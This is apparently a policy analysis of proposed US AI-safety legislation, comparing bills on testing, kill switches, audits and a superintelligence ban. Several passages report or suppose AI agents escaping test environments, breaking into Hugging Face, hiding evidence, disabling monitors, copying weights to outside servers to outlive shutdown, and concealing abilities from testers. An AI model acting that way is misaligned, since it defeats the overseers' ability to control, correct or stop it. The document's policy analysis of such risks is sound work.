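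The bill's definition of superintelligence requires a system to match people at most tasks, which is roughly what AGI means and a lower standard of intelligence than the Future of Life Institute sets. But the system must also be able to modify itself, so one that outperformed every human but lacked this ability would not qualify. This definition would determine what companies could build if it were used in a ban, but it triggers no duty or prohibition in S. 2938, because the term appears only in the instructions on what the department should study.

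The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly, listing seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. Some are what researchers fear, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or pursuing goals that the designers did not intend. But an AI system also meets the definition if it behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that answered in English after its operator had told it to use Spanish would count, and so would the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The department could truthfully report loss of control in nearly every model it tested, and Congress would learn little from the total. Testers would need their own categories to distinguish dangerous behaviour from harmless failures to follow instructions.

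Loss of control is one of several "adverse AI incidents" whose likelihood the department would have to measure. The others include use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The list also covers scheming, which means deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding a capability. Testers can check whether a model hides its abilities, but its effect on the labour market is harder to test because it depends on how many employers buy the model and how they use it.

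### One model from training to release

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text. Training will take about 6 × 1 trillion × 30 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start the run. It then has to participate in the department's programme, which the secretary must set up within 90 days of the bill's enactment.

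The company must give the department materials only "on request" and does not have to announce the run, so an official has to know enough to ask. The department can ask for the code, the training data, details of the model's architecture and training, and the weights, which are the parameters adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

The department then tests the model, in part with classified methods. A red team, acting as attackers, tries to get around the safeguards using techniques at least as good as those the department expects real attackers to use. Where feasible, the department also arranges assessments by independent outsiders and blind evaluations, in which the testers presumably don't know whose model they have.

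The bill's text does not make a model's release depend on test results or an official's approval. The company only has to be taking part in the programme and to have supplied what the secretary requested. For example, if the red team found that the model tried to switch off the software that monitors it in one test out of twenty, the department would count this as scheming, send the company a formal report and recommend ways to contain the model. The company could still release the model the next day.

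If the company refuses to hand over the weights, it breaks the law whether or not it releases the model, and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. It also may not deploy the model, where "deploy" means giving anyone access to it outside the company's custody. The company therefore can't sell subscriptions to the model or publish the weights for download.

The bill never defines participation. It does not say whether a company may release a model while tests are under way, or how long the department may take to finish them. A sympathetic secretary could therefore accept the requested files as participation, while a hostile one could insist that a company has not participated until the tests are complete, and keep asking for more material.

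A later House bill, the American AI Security Act, is clearer about when officials could hold back a model. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in November 2026. It would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing its model, but it could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives officials no real power to hold back a model and sets no time limit for doing so.

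### The report to Congress and nationalisation

The secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, and update it at least once a year. In it, the secretary would analyse the test results, including any signs that models can copy themselves or automate AI development. The secretary would also propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline how the government could continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and advise whether Congress should create a new agency or provide more money.

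The bill provides no new funding (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026), so the department would have to pay for expert testers out of its existing budget unless Congress appropriated more. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duty to participate would presumably end with it, so the bar on release would no longer have any effect.

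The bill mentions nationalisation once. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the department must develop "proposed options" for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The secretary would gain no power to seize a company or a model, and Congress would have to pass another law first. Even so, it is striking that a Republican senator wanted officials to study a government takeover of the leading AI companies. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an April article in the libertarian magazine Reason, wrongly claims that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it judged dangerous events probable enough. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, published when the senators introduced the bill, more accurately described nationalisation as something the programme might recommend.

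### Is $1 million a day enough?

A fine of $1 million a day would take about 0.1% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, although Biometric Update calls the fine "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". Alphabet reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or about $956 million a day, in results published on 4 February 2025. Most of that money came from advertising, not AI, but a company can pay a fine out of any of its revenue. The fine would hurt smaller companies far more. A year of fines would total $365 million, which is a tenth of the annual revenue of a developer that takes in $3.65 billion.

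The million dollars is a minimum, and a violator might have to pay much more. But the bill gives no formula for a higher amount, such as a percentage of revenue, so nobody can predict how severe it would be. If a company of Alphabet's size paid only the minimum, Biometric Update's claim would be wrong.

The bar on deployment may matter more, because it would make releasing the model illegal, not just expensive. Companies that sell AI need other businesses to build on their models, and a bank, hospital or federal agency would hesitate to rely on one released illegally. The government might also ask a court to order the company to withdraw the model, but the bill doesn't mention court orders, and the only penalty it names for breaking the bar is the same daily fine. So the bar would work best on companies that want to stay within the law, or whose customers do. It would have no effect on a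 company that never planned to release the model.

### Could the bill stop superintelligence?

The bill could inform a decision to stop superintelligence but could not itself stop it. Even if the department's tests showed that a model had all three listed characteristics, the developer could lawfully keep training it and, if still participating, sell it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits, would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

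The bill covers models that a company uses only internally, though weakly. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it starts a training run, so the secretary could demand an unreleased model and test it. The company might argue that a system built purely for its own research is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but that defence would be weak if the research went into products for sale. The bar on deployment applies only when someone outside the company gets access. Companies would automate AI research internally, where Kokotajlo expected the most dangerous step to occur. The department might observe this if it had requested the right materials, but it could not order a halt.

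The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but an analysis on its governance site, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), is enthusiastic about the bill. The analysis, which gives its author's personal view, praises the bill for concentrating on catastrophic failures such as loss of control and scheming, and for taking superintelligence seriously enough to consider nationalisation. It also welcomes the deadline for a permanent plan, which would bring the subject before Congress whether or not members had asked for it.

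One major criticism of the bill is that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a system or use it internally, even though superintelligence could threaten everyone before a company deployed it even to its own staff. This criticism is right about disclosure but understates the secretary's power to request information. The bill does not require developers to notify the government, and Congress could close much of that gap by requiring companies to register large training runs in advance.

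MIRI's author also wanted the department's plan to cover development abroad, because a superintelligence built in any country would endanger everyone. The plan would explain how the United States could get assurance about other countries, most likely through agreements that each side could verify. The bill doesn't require this, though the department could still include it.

The analysis concedes that the bill "does not, by itself, prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence". It argues that the bill would still be a useful foundation, giving the government people who can assess advanced AI, a precedent for imposing even small burdens on developers, and more credibility in negotiations with other countries. This argument depends on Congress acting on what it learns, and Congress did little with the recommendations of Schumer's working group in 2024. Test results for named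 models might be harder to ignore than a general plan. But if Congress had enacted the bill at the start of 2027, the first recommendation could have arrived as late as the end of that year. Kokotajlo estimates about an even chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which would have left Congress about a year to turn the recommendation into law.

Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, considers testing before deployment important but "not enough". He also wants companies to report harmful events so that the government can learn from what happens after release. The bill has no standing system for reporting incidents, although the annual updates to Congress might include some incidents. Kokotajlo's warning that models increasingly recognise tests is another reason not to rely on a single evaluation before release.

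### The objections in Reason

The bill does not require developers to get the department's approval before deployment, although Reason's first article says it does. The article also quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball's remark is harder to dismiss, because an official who can keep requesting documents and decide what counts as participation could delay a release for months without formally refusing it. The sponsors could address his concern by defining participation and setting a deadline for the tests.

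The magazine also objects that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products that could otherwise go to maintaining American dominance in AI. The compute threshold limits this cost to developers who can afford enormous training runs, and they already have most of the materials on the department's list. An open-ended delay would cost them more than the paperwork, which is another reason for a deadline.

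Reason's more recent article predicts that fewer people will want to advance the technology if the government can take any company whose product is too good, but this prediction rests on its misreading of the nationalisation clause. A cautious investor might still dislike federal officials planning a takeover, but a plan that needs a new act of Congress is a much smaller threat than a power to seize companies.

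A stronger objection, which the magazine does not develop, is that the bill would let the Department of Energy collect model weights from several companies without setting any rules for storing them or protecting trade secrets. A frontier model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into one government system might get them all. The department is used to guarding nuclear weapons secrets and, as Biometric Update notes, has powerful supercomputers and long experience of national security research. Those are good reasons to choose it over most agencies, but the bill should still have included security requirements.

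Supporters think the companies' own ambitions justify the intrusion. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could supersede human intelligence, Congress needs "to get serious about federal oversight" (FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" and said its purpose was to track national security risks (Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). "Modest" is fair in that the bill would place few limits on what companies can do, but less fair given what they would have to hand over.

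### The push for a vote in September 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. For almost six months Blumenthal was its only co-sponsor. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who leads one of the committee's subcommittees, joined in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but predicted opposition from the industry. Blackburn was also promoting a much broader AI bill of her own, and her office announced a draft of it the same week (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

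As of June, the bill tracker Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* page showed no action after the referral, and Legiplex, another tracker, listed no companion bill in the House. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* describes a House bill introduced in July for a similarly named Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program, which the agency in charge of nuclear weapons would run. The bill had one co-sponsor, a Democrat.

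After the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. Solender (2026) reported their argument on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote that recent attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender mentions no changes to the bill's original text.

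The breach is a good argument for testing by someone other than the developer, but a weaker one for this bill. The agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests, so a ban on giving outsiders access to a model would not have prevented the escape. The department might have spotted the agents' tendencies earlier if it had already requested and tested the models, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to accept the department's advice on containing them.

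The senators did not get a quick vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election, and he warned against smothering American innovation. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating a different bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal would have the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test products (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release. Cruz's committee held S. 2938, and he had little reason to schedule a markup while he was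 working on a rival proposal.

On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) listed continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals for the next Congress, but found no consensus on what a final law should contain. If S. 2938 does not pass before the current Congress ends, Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce it.

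## What would the kill switch and audit bills require?

S. 2938 would let officials study a dangerous model but not stop it. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties introduced two House bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a halt. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mainly about shutting down systems that companies already sell. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would require audits and incident reports, and its emergency power would extend to models still in development.

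### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market cloud prices. A company would have duties only if it offered such a system to others, such as through a website or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that spent billions on a model but sold nothing would have no duties. The homeland security secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so officials could extend the duties to such a laboratory without a new law. They would also need to adjust the $100 million figure as computing gets cheaper, because the same money would buy more training.

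The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency's rules would require each covered company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow a model's output, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. These options matter because a hospital or power company may depend on the model. The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill would "establish" this graduated framework, but the secretary would only have to consider it.

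The government could order a halt only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. An AI system also causes an incident if it sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from monitors, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot that answers in the wrong language would count as loss of control under S. 2938 but probably not as a covered incident here, because this bill mentions disobedience only in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" would not count either. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it.

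Before issuing an order, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, and tell users how the order affected them. Officials would verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

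Lieu defended the bill by citing an episode in June, when the Commerce Department decided that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. The department issued an export control directive, and the models went offline. Lieu complained that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that had no defined thresholds and no options short of a shutdown. He is right that an emergency is a bad time to invent a procedure. But his bill would not have authorised that shutdown, because it allows an order only after an incident "has occurred", and weak safeguards do not count as an incident.

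His office's press release claims that the bill addresses both the Anthropic episode and the Hugging Face breach. The claim about the breach is also doubtful, because the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the breach, and the exemption for tests might cover what OpenAI's agents did.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act developed from the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The House referred the new bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Larger developers would have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional ones.

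| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report serious incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Register with the Commerce Department; publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year |
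| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only a new law could extend the bill to dangerous models trained with less compute.

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer follows its own plan. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. A company could still pass by following a weak plan, although the department would set minimum requirements for the plan's contents.

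For very large developers, the bill therefore adds "independent verification organizations", which the department would license. They would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, including for models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months. The company would have two weeks to explain how it would carry out their recommendations. If an organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

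The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

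Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That is a weak standard for very powerful AI, because a developer that accepted Stuart Russell's $14 quadrillion valuation of AGI could use it to defend a considerable chance of disaster. Josh Gottheimer objects to relying on outside testers for a different reason. He says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. The bill partly anticipates the capacity problem by requiring an annual study of whether there are enough qualified organisations.

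A developer of any size would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. These reports would address Andy Kim's worry about unreported incidents. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said of the Hugging Face breach that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). But her bill would mostly allow such incidents to stay private, because the reports would be confidential and Congress would get only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028. State attorneys general could ask for the reports themselves.

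The emergency power is much stronger. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk can be present or impending, and no incident has to happen first. The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

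This would be "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on such grounds, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Even the president could not use another route. That would discourage the kind of improvisation Lieu complained about, but it conflicts with his bill, the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could challenge a homeland security order based on imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act does not refer to the Commerce Department's power, as the FRONTIER Act would require it to.

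The preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The June draft would have gone further by preempting state laws on the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

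### If an unreleased model escapes

Suppose both bills are law and their rules are in force. A company that already sells AI models has annual revenue of $20 billion and has recently spent $15 billion on AI development. It has trained a new model using 2 × 10^26 operations. On a Monday morning, before the release, engineers discover that the model left its test environment over the weekend and broke into another firm's servers, though nobody was hurt.

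Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has until Thursday morning to tell the Commerce Department. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the escape would almost certainly count. The report must explain whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the model had got into hospital equipment and put lives in immediate danger, the company would also have to tell a law enforcement agency by Tuesday morning. The department could then order an extra assessment by the company's verification organisation.

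Under the Kill Switch Act, the company might not have to report anything. It would argue that the escape happened during structured testing, which is exempt. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the model had left it. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The company could also argue that its duties concern only models it offers to others. Its existing products make it a covered company, but it is unclear whether its duties then extend to an unreleased model. If officials won both arguments, the company would have 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security.

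The homeland security secretary could then order a shutdown. The commerce secretary could act without settling those arguments, but would have to determine that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the break-in did as little damage as the one at Hugging Face, it would not be enough, and the commerce secretary would have to base that finding on what the model might do next.

If neither secretary issues an order, the company can keep training and testing the escaped model. A homeland security order could stop the model running. But the measures listed in the Kill Switch Act concern the use of a model, and none mentions training, so work on a successor could probably continue. A commerce order could also halt training. It would normally apply to the named model, modified versions of it, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The company could continue separate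 projects, including automated AI research by its other models, unless the secretary named those models too.

### Trahan's November revision

Politico reported that by November Trahan was rewriting her bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The July text does not mention recursive self-improvement, but it would already require large developers to send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months.

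Kokotajlo's test of the companies' promises depends on measurements of automated research. The disclosures required by Trahan's bill could supply them, but would not limit how fast a company could develop AI. It isn't clear what developers would have to disclose. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that Trahan released a section-by-section summary on 19 November but not the full text.

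The revision would also turn the preemption clause into a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. Under the July text, a state could not require developers to report incidents within 24 hours. Under the revised version it could, assuming that a shorter deadline counts as more protective. Some state laws would be harder to compare with the federal one, such as a law that required faster reports but fewer audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

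Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues give no reason. The most likely reason is preemption. In July his office promoted the bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and a federal floor would leave much of that patchwork in place. But he might instead object to the new audits, or still be negotiating. Trahan may not need his support in the next House, where Democrats will have at least 259 seats. In the Senate they will have 56, so the bill would need Republican votes to reach the 60 required for cloture.

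### The Stop Rogue AI Act

On 3 September, Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, in response to the breach. It is mainly for organisations that have AI agents on their networks. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for finding those agents, verifying who made them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. A hospital, for example, might discover that a supplier's software contained an agent able to read patient records, and block that agent.

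NIST does not enforce its standards, so these would in effect be voluntary unless another law, a regulator or a contract made them compulsory. Gottheimer's claim that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" is therefore exaggerated, since drivers must have a licence. The standards might help a company like Hugging Face notice an intruder, but they would not require a company like OpenAI to report an escape or shut down the model responsible, as the other two bills might.

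Lawler defended this approach by criticising state moratoriums on data centres. He said that "a pause is not a safeguard" and that moratoriums do nothing to identify the agents already on a hospital's network. That is true, but an inventory of agents would not stop a developer from building a more dangerous one. Gottheimer also seems to think standards are not enough. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he said the government should test new models and tell companies to make changes before release. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make such reviews compulsory.

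### Would a shutdown order come in time?

A company can shut down only the computers it controls, so if a model copied its weights to a server abroad, the copy would keep running after the company switched off its own machines. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the Kill Switch Act, said in the sponsors' press release that in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. He meant this as a reason to give the government shutdown power, but it is also a reason to doubt that the power would work against a more capable system.

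The order might also come too late. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A reporting deadline of 15 days or 72 hours would not have helped before then, because it starts only when the company knows of a problem. Neither House bill requires the kind of automatic kill switch that Russell proposed in 2023.

The FRONTIER Act has some advantage here because outside organisations would regularly examine internal use and the commerce secretary could act before an incident, though someone would have to recognise the danger first.

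The Kill Switch Act's supporters disagree about what it is for. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill a great step but said Congress needed to do more about the risk of extinction. Mark Beall, who had warned a House committee against racing to superintelligence, said "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted that the bill would let American AI accelerate. If Beall is right, the bill could bring superintelligence closer.

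The sponsors do not claim to be preventing superintelligence. Moran said AI would keep advancing, "and it should", and that the issue needed "achievable policy". Obernolte's office reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but wanted one that "can actually pass this Congress". This is a reasonable reply to people who want a ban, because a limited power that becomes law would do more good than a prohibition that never gets a vote. Incident reports might also give a later Congress evidence for a stricter law.

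So far, the narrower bills have not passed either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act in mid-November, far short of a House majority. Lieu said in August that his bill had to pass "this year", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), but it was still not law on 4 December.

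Such powers can also restrict development. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary could stop work on a model indefinitely by renewing an order every 90 days, as long as they kept finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary who doubted the danger, as President Trump does, could choose never to issue an order.

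## What would the Sanders–Casar bill ban?

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department is ready to regulate it. The kill switch and audit bills would let a cabinet secretary decide whether to stop a dangerous model, whereas this bill would have Congress make much of that decision in advance. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 and 24 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

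Press accounts often run the bill's restrictions together, although they apply to different systems and would end in different ways.

| Restriction | What it applies to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanently |
| Ban on "precursor characteristics" | AI with particular dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people | For each system, apparently until the developer removes the ability |
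| Pause | Development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Until the new department has its staff and rules |
| Charters and approval | Companies that build or sell advanced AI, and their new models | From the end of the pause onwards |

The ban goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let governments lift a prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. A permanent ban would stay in force until Congress passed another law, even if every scientist were satisfied.

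### What counts as superintelligence?

The bill would ban any AI system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also ban any system that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports from the bill's text that a system of the second kind must be able both to plan such an act and to carry it out.

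Three weeks earlier, in a one-page summary of 3 September titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar had defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill replaces "match or exceed" with "exceeds" and "a broad range" with "most", which makes the ban considerably narrower.

Suppose officials divided human cognitive work into 100 kinds of task, such as translating a contract or planning a clinical trial, and a model matched skilled people at 60 of the tasks but surpassed them at none. The earlier definition would probably ban this model, because 60 tasks are a broad range and matching people is enough. The definition in the bill as introduced would allow it. The model is close to what most people mean by AGI, so the change removed AGI from the ban.

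A second model surpasses people at 30 tasks and is useless at the other 70. Prosecutors could have argued that 30 tasks are a broad range, but not that they are most of the 100. A third model surpasses people at 55 tasks and fails at 45, so the bill would ban it under either definition. The Future of Life Institute would not call the third model superintelligent, because its definition requires AI to outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Even the narrower version of the bill would therefore ban systems less capable than those the best-known campaign for a ban is about.

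On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. A prosecutor could have quoted Brockman as evidence that Astra was illegal under the earlier definition, but a claim to have reached AGI would not be enough under the definition in the introduced bill.

Neither version specifies which humans the AI must exceed. A chatbot may know more than an average adult about most academic subjects but less than the leading specialist in each. Companies may already be close to breaking the law, or past that point, if the comparison is with an average adult, but they are much further from it if the comparison is with the best specialists. The choice of comparison affects the definition's reach more than anything else in it, and the sponsors' summaries do not specify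 which one applies.

The earlier summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. The release of 23 September doesn't repeat that phrase, which would make a developer responsible for what a competent outsider could easily do to its model. The omission matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer could publish one just below the forbidden level and leave others to modify it to reach that level.

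In public, the sponsors describe superintelligence differently than their bill does. Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described it as AI too powerful for people to control or turn off. Both descriptions include loss of control, but the bill's intelligence test does not, so an AI system that outperformed people in most fields would be illegal even if it obeyed every shutdown command. S. 2938, by contrast, includes the possibility of evading human control in its definition. Sanders and Casar could reply that nobody knows how to prove that an obedient system would stay obedient, so the law has to forbid it before anyone finds out. That position is coherent, but it requires the public to accept a broader ban than one on uncontrollable machines.

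The power test could apply to a narrower system that the intelligence test would miss. An AI agent might be poor at law, medicine and history but so good at breaking into computers that it could take over a country's electricity and communications. It would be hard to prove that a system meets the power test, because testers cannot check directly whether it could overthrow a government. They would have to infer this from smaller feats, such as breaking into a replica of a power company's network.

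### The precursor abilities

The bill would separately ban AI that shows "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A system with one of these abilities need not be superintelligent, since a model that could help make a nerve agent might be worse than a child at most other tasks.

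Sanders's office helped to blur the distinction. Its 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, put systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" under the same heading as superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* then listed both as things the bill would prohibit. A reader could easily conclude that the bill treats any model that resists being switched off as a superintelligence.

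The new department would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, but for other systems it would supervise only the removal of dangerous capabilities. If removal is the remedy, a developer could keep such a system only after the forbidden ability was gone. That may explain why accounts of the precursor rules vary in severity. Roll Call calls them a ban, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

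In the short run, the precursor ban might affect more companies than the ban on superintelligence. OpenAI's agents tried to hide evidence of what they had done in July, which is deception in the ordinary sense. But chatbots often state falsehoods confidently, and a department that counted every falsehood as deception would have to ban nearly all chatbots. Like the testers under S. 2938, officials would need a narrower standard, perhaps one limited to a model that misleads the people responsible for it about its actions or abilities.

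Removing an ability is also difficult. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but the knowledge may remain and someone may find a way to extract it. If models recognise tests, as Kokotajlo warned, one that seems to have lost an ability may only be concealing it. Some dangerous abilities are also useful. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but a model that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine has much of the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous. Because a good textbook also provides some uplift, the department would have to decide how much help counts.

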